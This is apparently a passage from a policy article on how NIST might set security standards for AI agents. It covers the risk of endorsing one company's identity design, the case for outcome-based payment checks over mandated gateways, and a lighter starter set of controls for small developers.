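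Wallsten and Oh Lam don't think any one company currently has enough power to write the standard for its own benefit. The replies came from firms that make models, identity services, monitoring tools and other parts of an agent system, and no part of the market is concentrated enough for one firm to decide the outcome. They see more danger in the choice of a standard, especially for agent identity, where several companies are promoting their own approaches. If NIST chose one company's design, every other firm would have to build for it, and that company could keep its advantage for years.

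NIST could reduce this risk by specifying a result and leaving the design open. If it required software outside the model to check every payment, companies could use AWS's gateway, but a two-person company could also write a short program to do the check. If NIST required a central gateway, that program would not qualify, even if it blocked the same payments. The disadvantage of leaving the design open is that auditors would have to test many different designs, which takes more skill than checking for an approved product.

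NIST's January outline for its planned overlays assumes that an organisation already has a security programme and has put the moderate baseline in place. Many small developers have not done this, and would have to before they could use an overlay. NIST has said it will revisit the assumption and has asked for alternatives. One alternative would be a short starter set of controls for small companies, with a separate identity for each agent, narrow permissions and a fixed limit on payments.
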